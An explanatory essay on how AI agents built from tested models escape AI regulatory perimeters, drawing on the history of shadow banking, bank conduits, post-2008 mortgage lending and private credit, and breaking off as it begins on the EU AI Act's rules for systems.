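# How New AI Capabilities Escape Existing Oversight, and What Shadow Banking Shows About It

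## What is a regulatory perimeter, and how does activity end up outside it?

A regulatory perimeter is the line between the firms, products or activities that a set of rules covers and those it does not. Lawyers and economists use the term mostly for banking, but many industries have a perimeter. The best-documented example of activity outside one is shadow banking, which is bank-like lending and funding that takes place outside banking supervision. Artificial intelligence now has perimeters too. Lawmakers drew many of them around AI models, the trained programs that take in and produce text or images, but companies increasingly sell and use larger systems built from those models.

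Suppose a retailer licenses a language model that its developer assessed before release, mainly by asking it questions and grading the answers. The retailer leaves the model unchanged but connects it to a web browser and a payment account, and adds a short program that keeps asking it for the next step until the shelves are restocked. The resulting system compares suppliers, fills in order forms and spends money. Nobody has assessed it doing any of those things, even though the developer tested the model.

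*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. Over a month the machine lost money, partly because Claude kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost. A later version, with improved models and a second AI acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A regulator who tested only the model could hardly have predicted how the system would perform in either place.

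### The parts of a rule

A rule has a trigger, which is the fact that brings something under the rule, a duty, which is what the rule requires, and a duty-bearer, who must carry it out. When a town inspects restaurant kitchens, serving food to the public is the trigger, keeping the kitchen clean is the duty, and the owner is the duty-bearer. Someone who cooks for friends is outside the perimeter, even if their kitchen is dirty, because they don't serve the public.

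Some perimeters also benefit the firms inside them. *Fenceposts Without a Fence* (Di Lucido, Tabor and Zhang, 2023) describes the perimeter of American banking as a bargain in which a charter allows a firm to do the business of banking, and the firm accepts supervision and limits on its conduct. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law so far, requires no regulatory approval before an AI system goes on the market, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out. A firm that stays outside the Act's stricter categories therefore gives up nothing comparable to a bank charter.

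Rules also differ in what they apply to. Some apply to a type of company, such as the requirement that banks hold capital and report to a supervisor. Others apply to an activity, such as selling alcohol, so supermarkets and petrol stations must both check customers' ages. A rule for AI can apply to a model, much as a circuit breaker's safety test applies to the part and is done once by the manufacturer. It can also apply to an assembled system, like the inspection of a house's finished wiring, which is necessary because an electrician can make a dangerous installation out of safe parts.

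These choices can be combined. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 study of British AI policy, uses medicines as an example: the manufacturer must show that a drug is safe enough to sell, the doctor must prescribe it properly, and the patient may not resell it. The study treats such layering as normal in many fields and disputes the common argument that governments should regulate only the uses of AI. The choice of unit still matters, because each leaves something different uncovered. A model, for example, is less stable than a circuit breaker. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some developers update their models almost weekly, and proposes the company as the unit instead.

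### Models, scaffolds and agents

Official definitions of an AI "model" are poor. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the border between model and system ambiguous in many of them. For today's neural networks, the paper proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training sets) and its architecture (the pattern of calculation that uses those numbers). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. On this view, the capacity to act belongs to the system. A language model on its own turns text into text and cannot open a web page.

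The software that lets it do so is called the scaffold. In a typical design, the scaffold sends the model a goal, a description of the available tools and a record of events so far. The model returns text, which may name a tool and the input for it, such as a search term. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. This loop continues until the model returns a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or money. The whole arrangement is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions through tools, with limited human direction. The retailer in the example made an agent by writing a scaffold.

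Training compute is the computation a developer uses to make a model before release. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs the model. The user decides much of it after release, and an agent can use a great deal, since every turn of its loop runs the model again. The retailer can make its additions without changing the training compute, and so without triggering a rule based on it, such as the AI Act's presumption of "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP.

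A Chinese court has already relied on the distinction between model and system in a criminal case. Sun and colleagues cite the case, in which the court found the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, guilty of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them and not with the underlying model because components of the application had drawn the material out. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that EU law also regulates an agent built on another company's model separately from the model, with its own duty-bearers. But a legal category for systems may not fit agents. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a survey of how instruments from four continents define agentic AI, concludes that the definitions are both too broad and too narrow. They include systems that pose no special risk as agents, and they miss the engineering decisions that determine how risky a given deployment is.

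### Four routes to the outside

Commentators often call every escape from regulation "regulatory arbitrage". Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds little agreement on what the phrase covers, and warns that using it so broadly encourages the view that all regulation is futile. It helps to distinguish four cases.

An activity can move to an actor the rule does not cover. If a bank responds to stricter rules by making fewer loans of some kind, a finance company that takes no deposits can make them instead, so the lending continues even though the bank has complied. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) raises a similar concern about AI, that if only the developers of general-purpose models must provide safety assessments and guarantees, the specialists who turn those models into medical or financial products may escape responsibility for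 safety.

An activity can also stay where it is and change its legal form, which is regulatory arbitrage proper. Partnoy's *The Law of Two Prices* (2019) explains that this exploits the difference between a deal's economic substance and its legal treatment. Pollman's *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (2019) collects examples from technology companies. The internet radio service Pandora bought a conventional radio station so that the law would class it as a mixed business and it would pay lower music royalties. Facebook used a change of jurisdiction. Before Europe's data protection law took effect, it rewrote its terms to move responsibility for the data of 1.5 billion users from its Irish office to its American headquarters, which was under looser privacy law. Goodhart and Lastra's *Border problems* (2010) treats the border between states as a second porous boundary, beside the one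 between regulated and unregulated firms.

Proxy drift does not require anyone to restructure. Regulators can seldom measure danger directly, so they pick a trigger that stands for it, and technology then changes the relation between the two. A compute threshold works as a proxy for capability as long as more training is the main way to make models more capable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the decline of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, undermines the AI Act's triggers. This is partly because the triggers work best when authorities can watch a small group of known leading models, and the paper predicts that many more companies will produce frontier models once pretraining stops being the main source of progress. A drifting trigger can miss dangerous systems that use few resources and catch harmless ones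 that use many, a problem that *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes in technical proxies generally.

Finally, something can be new enough that no rule ever applied to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that links systems from several suppliers, through tools that the user's company chose. The AI Act regulates a system and its provider, but the chain has no provider in the Act's sense. Nobody has to assess the combination, and no article deals with one system delegating authority to another. The same study scores how far several regimes, including those of the EU, China and the United States, cover each layer of an AI deployment. The average is 1.9 for the four older layers, which include the source data and the model, and 1.0 for the four agentic layers. The scores involve judgement, but the pattern fits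 the timing, since legislators settled the main ideas before agents were widely used.

### Intent and remedy

Arbitrage involves an intention to lower the cost of complying with a rule, and proxy drift by definition does not. Activity that starts outside the perimeter usually doesn't either, although an inventor may well know where the perimeter lies. When activity moves to an uncovered actor, the move may or may not be meant to avoid a rule. A bank that sets up an affiliate to hold its riskier loans is trying to avoid one, but a borrower who takes a cheaper offer from a finance company may never have heard of the rule.

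A remedy for one route can be useless against another. Supervisors can counter deliberate restructuring by looking past the legal form. *The Case for a Normatively Charged Approach to Regulating Shadow Banking* (Thiemann and Tröger, 2020) proposes a procedure in which the supervisor asks who would bear the losses of a new financial structure in a rare and severe downturn. If the answer is a regulated bank, the supervisor treats the structure as existing rules would treat a bank that held the same risk openly. The new structure then carries the same regulatory burden as the old one, so nobody has a reason to adopt it merely to save on compliance costs, and structures with some other merit survive.

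Looking past a disguise does not help when a threshold has drifted, because nothing is disguised. Someone has to measure again what the threshold was supposed to measure. Moving the threshold will not work for long if firms reorganize to stay below each new figure. When the activity has moved to an actor the rules don't cover, policymakers can either extend the duty to that actor or restrict its ties to those already covered. When the activity is unprecedented, someone has to decide whether the purpose of the old rules extends to it, and that decision often falls to a legislature.

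Intent is hard to observe, but Partnoy's abstract in volume 107 of the *Georgetown Law Journal* still asks scholars to consider whether those engaged in arbitrage reasonably believed that their transactions deserved the favourable treatment. Behaviour offers a rougher test. Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues (2009) write in *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* that activity clusters just below the size at which a rule begins to apply. By the same reasoning, many AI models just under a compute threshold would suggest avoidance, while capable systems spread far below it would suggest drift. The retailer's agent could have arisen either way. Most likely the retailer just wanted its stock ordered, but a developer might also leave the tools out of its product so that the customer adds them and takes on the duties.

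### Goodhart's boundary problem

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics and a former adviser to the Bank of England, argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that regulation which "actually bites" penalises firms inside the boundary relative to those just outside, and so sends business towards the unregulated. He spelled out the steps a year later in a report with Brunnermeier and other colleagues. An effective rule stops firms from doing what they would otherwise choose to do, which usually lowers their profits. Returns outside the boundary then look better by comparison, so customers and capital move there, and regulated firms open connected businesses outside the boundary to avoid losing the trade.

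They use the "narrow bank", an old proposal to confine government protection to banks that hold only safe, liquid assets, to show how a regulatory boundary adds to both booms and crashes. Such a bank earns little, so it can pay its depositors little. Savers move to unprotected banks that pay more, and those banks end up providing most of the credit. In a panic the savers rush back, which forces the unprotected banks to sell assets at whatever price they can get.

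It follows that if firms are not looking for ways around a new rule, the rule may be ineffective. Brunnermeier and colleagues think that regulating no financial firms would be politically unacceptable and that controlling all of them is incompatible with a market economy. They instead recommend drawing the line where customers cannot easily switch from one side to the other, making rules most restrictive only when the danger is greatest, and moving the boundary as markets change.

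They also deny that leakage makes regulation pointless. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, the London office development, British bank regulators were relieved, because their job was to keep British banks from failing and foreign banks had taken the risk. How far this reasoning applies to AI depends on what a rule is for. If a rule is meant to protect the public from a harmful agent, the public is no safer when a different company runs the agent.

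The boundary problem is a claim about incentives, so it explains deliberate moves and competitive ones, but not drift, which would happen even if compliance were free. In finance, other forces can outweigh the pressure it describes. Pollman argues that there is not more arbitrage, despite the law's many gaps, because laws come bundled with things companies want, such as capital and skilled workers, and because blatant avoidance loses companies public approval. Di Lucido and colleagues find that pressure on the American banking perimeter can end in scandal or crisis, after which reform nearly always expands the perimeter.

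In *A Macroprudential Perspective on the Regulatory Boundaries of U.S. Financial Assets*, Arseneau, Brang and colleagues (2022) estimate that institutions under some form of prudential oversight held roughly 65 per cent of American financial institutions' assets in the early 1980s and about 75 per cent by 2020. Their data leave out hedge funds and private equity firms, which probably account for some of the activity outside the perimeter. The trend reversed during the credit boom before the 2008 crisis, when institutions outside the perimeter took on a larger role in lending.

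## Why did banking activity move outside banking supervision?

Supervision makes lending more expensive for a bank, and before the 2008 crisis a bank could avoid much of that expense by holding the same loans in a different legal form. Many of the lenders that grew outside supervision in those years did the same work as banks, and banks had set up some of the largest. After the crisis, lending also moved to companies that no bank owned or guaranteed. Economists have better evidence on why this later shift happened, because they could compare banks that new rules affected heavily with banks that the rules barely affected.

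### What banks do and why governments supervise them

Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, which economists call maturity transformation. Depositors can withdraw their money at any time, while a family repays its mortgage over decades. Banks also perform liquidity transformation, which means they hold assets that are hard to sell quickly, such as a loan to a local builder, and give depositors a claim they can spend like cash. Both services are valuable because households want access to their savings and companies want loans that lenders won't call in at short notice. Banks can provide these services as long as only a few depositors want their money on the same day.

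Banks fund their lending mostly with borrowed money, which economists call high leverage. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues report that the average bank funds almost 90 per cent of its assets with debt, most of it short-term. Suppose a bank has made $100 of loans, using $92 from depositors and $8 from shareholders, which is its capital. If loans worth $5 go bad, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If loans worth $10 go bad, the bank cannot repay all its depositors in full. A depositor who suspects this does best to withdraw before the others do, and a bank facing many withdrawals has to sell its loans quickly at low prices. Such a run can ruin a bank that would have survived if its depositors had left their money in.

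Governments guard against runs by insuring deposits, and central banks lend to banks that are short of cash. But this protection also encourages banks to take risks. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) set out the standard argument in *Securitization without risk transfer* that a bank's owners keep the profits of lending in good years but do not bear all the costs of a crisis, so they borrow more than is good for everyone else. Government guarantees strengthen this incentive.

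Capital requirements are meant to correct this by making shareholders provide a minimum portion of the money a bank lends. When a bank "holds" $8 of capital against a loan, $8 of the money it lent came from shareholders, who take losses first. The $8 is not set aside in a vault. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, so the requirement raises the bank's costs, and costs of this kind drive Goodhart's boundary problem.

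### How a conduit worked

The asset-backed commercial paper conduit was one of the main ways for a bank to avoid the cost. The bank, known as the sponsor, sets up a separate company, the conduit, whose only business is to hold assets. The conduit buys loans or securities from the sponsor, its customers or other financial firms. Most of these assets run for three to five years.

To pay for them, the conduit sells commercial paper, which is an IOU that usually falls due within 30 days. The buyers are mostly money market funds, which look for very safe investments. When one batch falls due, the conduit repays it by selling another. Like a bank, it borrows short-term and lends long-term.

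Money market funds would be unlikely to buy a conduit's paper if it were backed only by five-year loans. The sponsor therefore guarantees the paper by promising to repay it at maturity if the conduit cannot sell more. The guarantee also helps the paper earn the top credit rating, and most money market funds could not legally buy it without that rating.

Acharya and colleagues distinguish several kinds of guarantee, of which two matter most. A credit guarantee requires the bank to pay regardless of what happens to the conduit's assets, while a liquidity guarantee requires it to pay only if the assets are not in default. A liquidity guarantee therefore appears to cover only a temporary shortage of buyers and to leave investors with the risk that the loans go bad.

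In practice the bank's guarantee covered credit risk too, because of how the contracts defined default. For rated securities, default usually meant a downgrade below investment grade, and for unrated loans it meant that late payments had passed a set level. Both tend to happen slowly. The commercial paper had a median maturity of 28 days, so investors who heard bad news could decline to buy again and collect their money from the bank before the assets counted as in default, leaving the bank with the assets.

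### The capital arithmetic

Capital rules nevertheless treated the two guarantees very differently. Under the international standards of the time, a bank needed capital equal to 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. The risk weight was 100 per cent for an ordinary company loan and less for safer assets. A promise to lend or pay in future also had a conversion factor, the fraction of the promise that counted as a loan already made. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies Issue Final Rule on Capital Requirements for Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Programs* (2004) gives the factors that American banks had to use from September 2004.

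For $100 of loans with a risk weight of 100 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Where the $100 of loans sits | Conversion factor | Capital the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| On the bank's balance sheet | Counts in full | $8.00 |
| In a conduit with a credit guarantee | 100% | $8.00 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee of more than one year | 50% | $4.00 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee of one year or less | 10% | $0.80 |
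| The same short guarantee before the 2004 rule | 0% | $0.00 |

A bank that moved its loans to a conduit and wrote a one-year guarantee needed 80 cents of capital for every $100 of loans ($100 × 10% × 100% × 8%). This was a tenth of what it needed before, although it still stood to lose almost as much if the loans went bad. For $100 of securities with the top AAA rating, which had a risk weight of 20 per cent, the requirement fell from $1.60 to 16 cents.

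Most real conduits required slightly more capital, because the sponsor also guaranteed the credit of 5 to 10 per cent of the assets. *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), the full text of the rule from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, includes an example. A bank guarantees the credit of 10 per cent of the assets and the liquidity of all of them. On $100 of ordinary loans, it would need $1.52 of capital: 80 cents for the credit guarantee and 72 cents for the liquidity guarantee on the other 90 per cent.

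A rough estimate by Acharya and colleagues suggests that the saving on capital was large enough to explain why conduits existed. If shareholders expect a return 5 percentage points higher than lenders do, avoiding $8 of capital on each $100 saves a bank 40 cents a year. Deutsche Bank and Bank of New York Mellon, two of the few banks that reported conduit revenue separately, earned about 10 cents per $100. With full capital requirements, they would have lost about 30 cents.

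The estimate depends on two banks' figures and on the risk weight. At the 20 per cent weight for AAA securities, the same method gives a saving of only 8 cents, so a conduit full of these securities could have made a small profit even with full capital behind it. The argument that conduits existed only because of the capital rules is therefore weaker for AAA securities, which many conduits held, than for ordinary loans.

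### What the supervisors knew

Banks did not hide all this from their supervisors. The energy company Enron had used similar vehicles to conceal its debts, and after it collapsed in 2001, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, began to review such vehicles. In 2003 it decided that whoever bears most of a vehicle's risks or rewards must put the vehicle on its own balance sheet. If the capital rules had followed this accounting change, the saving would have disappeared.

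In July 2004, four American banking agencies permanently allowed banks to leave conduit assets out of their risk-weighted assets, even when those assets appeared in the banks' accounts. According to the OCC's text, sponsors "generally face limited risk exposure" to conduits. But the agencies also acknowledged there that a liquidity guarantee may oblige a bank to buy assets at the first sign of trouble, which exposes it to credit risk. They therefore replaced the old conversion factor of zero for these guarantees.

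The agencies had first proposed a factor of 20 per cent. Seven commenters objected that this was too high, and six of them suggested between 5 and 10 per cent. One warned that American banks would be at a disadvantage against foreign banks and non-bank lenders. The agencies largely agreed and settled on 10 per cent, which they thought was closer to the capital that banks kept for these guarantees. They also raised the proposed limit on funding overdue loans from 60 days late to 90. About 18 banking organisations were affected.

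American banks also had to meet a simpler requirement, the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets regardless of their risk. The agencies refused to exempt conduits, so the assets of any conduit on a bank's balance sheet counted towards the ratio. Banks got around this too, by selling outside investors an "expected loss note", whose holder would absorb the small losses that could be expected from past experience. The accounting rule then no longer required the sponsoring bank to include the conduit on its balance sheet. These notes amounted to only about 0.1 per cent of conduit assets, so the bank still carried nearly all the risk of a severe downturn. Acharya and colleagues report that Citibank restructured two large conduits this way and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

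Conduits were regulatory arbitrage in the strict sense, but supervisors had examined their legal form and accepted most of it, partly because banks had lost little on such guarantees in the past. Those losses were a poor guide, since the guarantees would cost banks large sums only in a crisis.

### Evidence that the rules mattered

Acharya and colleagues collected ratings reports on 938 conduits from 2001 to 2009. The market for asset-backed commercial paper, which the conduits issued, stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began. It stayed flat until late 2004, when banks knew how regulators would treat the conduits, and then grew quickly. The amount outstanding in the United States rose from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, more than the amount of Treasury bills.

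The timing alone proves little, because other things changed in those years too, above all the boom in mortgage lending. Comparing types of sponsor gives better evidence. Between September 2004 and July 2007, paper that commercial banks backed with liquidity guarantees rose from $500 billion to $900 billion. Mortgage companies and structured finance firms, which did not face the same capital rules, showed no comparable increase. In Spain and Portugal, supervisors demanded the same capital for a conduit's assets as for a bank's own, and banks there sponsored no conduits. This fits the arbitrage explanation, though two countries are a small sample.

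The study also compares 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets had more liquidity-guaranteed paper. A ratio one standard deviation lower went with additional conduit paper worth about 10 per cent of the bank's equity, compared with an average of 25 per cent. The comparison allows for permanent differences between banks, but something else, such as an appetite for growth, could also have changed at the same banks at the same time.

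A further test makes it less likely that banks short of capital simply wanted more assets of this kind. If they did, they should also have used conduits with credit guarantees, which protected investors about as well but saved no capital. But there is no relation between a bank's capital and its use of credit guarantees. Even so, Acharya and colleagues later softened their conclusion. They called regulatory arbitrage "the main motive" for conduits in their 2012 discussion paper, but "an important motive" in the published article.

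### Who paid in 2007

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, because it could no longer value them. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits had to pay on overnight paper jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the rate at which banks lend to one another. This was a run by fund managers, many of whom refused to buy new paper at all. By December the market had shrunk from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion.

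Acharya and colleagues traced every conduit to the end of 2008 and found that investors holding 97.5 per cent of their commercial paper were repaid in full. No conduit with a liquidity or credit guarantee defaulted. The defaults came from conduits with weaker guarantees, including structured investment vehicles, which funded themselves partly with longer-term debt that no bank had guaranteed. About 17 per cent of the commercial paper issued by structured investment vehicles defaulted.

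Sponsors bore nearly all the losses. Nobody published full figures, so the study assumes that conduit assets lost between 5 and 15 per cent of their value. On that assumption, sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, while outside investors lost between $1.7 billion and $5.2 billion. Commercial banks bore about three quarters of the sponsors' losses. These estimates may be low, because State Street, an American bank, took its conduits onto its balance sheet in 2009 and announced a pre-tax loss equivalent to more than 22 per cent of their assets.

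Some banks failed as a result. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, had $1.3 billion of capital but had sponsored $12.5 billion of paper. It needed a rescue on 17 August, eight days after the run began. Shareholders in other banks also noticed the danger. Over the three days around 9 August, the shares of a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than those of a bank with no conduits.

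Acharya and colleagues calculate that the 30 largest bank sponsors would have needed about $69 billion more capital if the conduits' assets had been on their own books. This capital would not have covered the worst losses. They argue that the main effect of requiring it would have been to make conduits too expensive to set up.

### Mortgages after 2008

The crisis led governments to impose stricter rules on banks, and lending moved again. This time many of the new lenders had no sponsor. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018), the best-known study of the change, found that shadow banks' share of new American mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. The shadow banks in this market are mortgage companies that take no deposits. Those that grew fastest were "fintech" lenders, which handle applications online.

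Regulation and better technology both favoured shadow banks, so the study had to separate their effects. It used four increases in the burden on banks: higher capital requirements, tougher treatment of the right to collect mortgage payments for a fee, lawsuits over past mortgages, and the transfer of some lenders to a new supervisor when their old one closed. Each affected some places more than others, depending on which banks operated there, so the study could compare changes in lending between places where local banks were heavily exposed and places where they were not. In all four cases, banks cut back more where the burden was heavier, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

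These comparisons are good evidence that regulation moved lending to shadow banks, but they do not show how much of the national trend it caused. The study estimates this with an economic model of the mortgage market, which attributes roughly 60 per cent of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30 per cent to technology. That split depends on the model's assumptions about how borrowers choose and about lenders' costs. Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*, an article on the study's 2017 draft, reports up to 55 per cent for regulation and 35 per cent for technology. It seems safe to conclude that regulation was the larger cause, but not to rely on the exact figure.

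Measured growth in shadow banks' market share also depends on the starting date. Buchak and colleagues note in their slides that the largest shadow banks left the market immediately after the crisis, before the sector's share began to grow again. Some of the later growth may therefore have been shadow banks regaining share they had lost.

Fintech companies attracted borrowers even though they charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than other lenders, apparently because people would pay for a more convenient service. A lender that benefits from lighter rules can also win business from banks by offering something new, so it is hard to classify the whole movement as arbitrage.

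Banks kept an advantage in loans that a lender has to hold itself. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, explains that shadow banks generally lack the funds to keep the mortgages they make, so they sell them, mostly to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that the American government created to buy home loans. These companies buy only "conforming" loans, which meet limits on size and quality. Shadow banks' share of the market for conforming loans rose from around 25 per cent in 2008 to almost 60 per cent in 2017.

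The government therefore helped lending move out of the banks by supporting the buyers the new lenders depended on. A later paper by Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, originally titled *The Limits of Shadow Banks*, accounts for this by modelling which loans each type of lender can keep. It finds that shocks to the market where lenders resell mortgages, such as the central bank's bond purchases, affect lending much more than changes in capital requirements do. Stricter rules push activity out of banks only to the extent that lenders outside the banking system can fund it.

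### Company loans

*The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) studies a different market, large loans to American companies. Several lenders usually make such a loan together, and each can later sell its share. The study uses federal supervisors' confidential records of who held each share from 1993 to 2014. Unlike the conduits, the buyers had no guarantee from the seller, so a bank that sold its share no longer bore the risk.

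Banks often sell loans because the borrower is in trouble, so simply comparing strong and weak banks would be misleading. The study therefore compares banks that hold parts of the same loan in the same year. If two banks have lent to the same airline and only the one short of capital sells, the airline's prospects cannot explain the difference. The study finds that, among banks holding the same loan, those with less capital sold more, especially when markets were nervous. They were most likely to sell loans that had stopped performing, which require banks to hold more capital.

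Non-banks bought a significant part of what the banks sold. When the capital of the banks in a lending group was one standard deviation lower, the non-bank share of the loan was 3.25 percentage points higher, compared with an average of about 23 per cent. The study also examines how the United States applied Basel III, the international capital standards that followed the crisis. Details of the American rules left some banks unexpectedly short of capital for reasons unrelated to their company lending, and those banks also sold loans to non-banks. This is stronger causal evidence than the conduit study provides, because the banks had not chosen their shortfall.

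The estimate explains why non-banks hold a larger share of some loans than of others, but not how much of their overall growth came from capital rules. Non-banks began buying company loans faster in the early 2000s, long before Basel III, mostly through investment funds and through vehicles that buy many loans and sell bonds backed by them.

Other regulatory changes had similar effects. Irani and colleagues cite work by de Roure, Pelizzon and Thakor on Germany, where stricter capital requirements after 2010 moved consumer lending to websites that match borrowers with individual savers. They also cite Elliehausen and Hannon, who found that an American law restricting how credit card companies manage risk led people to borrow from finance companies. But Neuhann and Saidi found that deregulation allowing banks to enter more lines of business also contributed to the growth of non-banks. A growing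 share for non-banks therefore does not by itself show that regulation has tightened.

During the 2008 crisis, companies whose loans had more non-bank funding beforehand found it harder to renew them, and they did not make up the difference with other loans of the same type. The prices of such loans also fell further. One standard deviation more non-bank funding accounts for about a fifth of the average fall. The effects were largest where the non-banks' own funding could disappear quickly, as it could for hedge funds and securities dealers. Non-banks did not fund loans at random, so hidden differences between the loans may explain some of this, although the study controls for the loans' terms.

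Irani and colleagues do not say whether the shift was harmful overall. Non-banks may have made loans cheaper in normal years, but the study does not measure this.

### When the bank lends to the new lender

In 2013 American supervisors issued guidance telling banks to apply stricter standards when deciding whether to make leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have heavy debts. The guidance did not change capital requirements. According to Irani and colleagues, Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) found that non-banks then entered the market and may have funded the new loans by borrowing from banks.

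A bank that used to lend $100 to an indebted retailer might now lend $70 to a fund, which adds $30 from its own investors and makes the same $100 loan. The bank is safer because the fund's investors absorb the first $30 of losses, but it can still lose money if the retailer's business collapses. Its supervisor now sees a loan to a fund instead of a loan to the retailer, and the guidance on leveraged lending no longer governs the decision to lend to the retailer.

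The "may" in the finding matters because a fund that borrows from a bank can spend the money on many things, so an increase in its borrowing does not prove that the bank funded any particular loan. The evidence that lending moved outside banks is stronger than the evidence about how much of the risk returned to them.

### Private credit

The same question now arises with private credit, in which investment funds raise money from investors such as pension funds and insurers, lend it directly to companies, and usually keep the loans. Many of these funds do not let investors withdraw their money for years, so they cannot suffer a run the way a conduit could. If such a fund also borrows little, its investors take the losses and the banks are mostly safe.

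Thiemann and Tröger apply their test of who bears the losses to credit funds. They say that more borrowing and more maturity transformation, among other features, could weaken the funds' natural stability. Some funds also use subscription credit facilities, bank loans they can draw on before collecting the money their investors have promised. A supervisor who looked only at a fund's investors would miss the bank that lends to it.

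Studies of other markets do not establish how much bank regulation contributed to the growth of private credit. Irani and colleagues used records that end in 2014 and cover loans shared by groups of lenders. *From banks to nonbanks*, by Albuquerque, Cerutti and colleagues, covers company lending around the world but also relies on shared loans. A company that borrows from one fund in a private deal may not appear in such data. The 60 per cent estimate for mortgages is not a reliable guide to private credit either, because private credit funds keep their loans, while the mortgage companies depended on government-backed buyers.

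### How much moved, and how the risk came back

The strongest causal evidence shows that when banks face higher regulatory costs for a loan, they make or keep fewer loans of that kind, and other lenders take over part of the business. This holds for different rules and different kinds of borrower. How much business moves depends on whether someone outside the banks will fund or buy the loans. Conduits could grow to over a trillion dollars because money market funds were willing to buy their guaranteed commercial paper, and mortgage companies could expand because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought their loans. The studies don't yield a single percentage for how much of shadow banking the rules created, because one measures a national trend and another measures differences between individual loans.

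The risk returned to banks by several routes. With conduits, it came through written guarantees, which supervisors could have read. Supervisors can also see a bank's loans to a fund, though they may not see the loans the fund makes. Risk that spreads through market prices is harder to trace. In *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the economist Gustavo Pessoa describes how trouble can start when a fund needs cash at once because its investors want to leave or its lenders demand more collateral. The fund sells what it can, prices fall, and other funds have to sell too. Banks are exposed because they lend to these funds, trade with them and hold similar assets. Pessoa presents no new data, but the 2008 fall in loan prices that Irani and colleagues measured is consistent with the first part of his argument.

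The amount of lending outside banking supervision is therefore a poor measure of the danger to supervised banks. A large fund that lends its investors' own money for ten years may pose little threat to banks. Sachsen Landesbank's conduits made up about 1 per cent of the market, yet they brought down the bank.

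## What do AI laws attach their duties to?

How much capital a bank needed for a conduit could depend on whether the bank's guarantee ran for more than a year. AI laws have equally exact triggers. As of December 2026, the main ones are how much computation went into a model, what a system is for and how much revenue a company has. Under the EU's AI Act and the comparable laws of California, New York and Illinois, connecting a model to tools and letting it act does not by itself create new duties, although European officials can take a model's use of tools into account.

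### Europe's rules for models

The AI Act has one set of duties for models and another for systems. The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and cover "general-purpose AI models". Article 3(63) defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many different systems.

Few developers could tell from those words whether they were covered. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a simpler test. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose training compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. But the Commission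 also calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions on both sides of the threshold. For example, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if its training compute was below the threshold.

The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell the companies that build on the model what they need to know about it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission's AI Office, which carries out this work, receives the documentation only when it asks for it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions.

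The Act sets stricter duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are those with "high-impact capabilities". Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* quotes the Act's definition of these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, and they can contest the classification.

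The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act such as the number of parameters and the size of the data set. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can also be decisive. This is the closest the Act comes to a trigger for agents, but it requires the Commission to make a decision about a particular model. A model below 10^25 FLOP does not enter the category just because customers have begun to run it as an agent.

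### Europe's rules for systems

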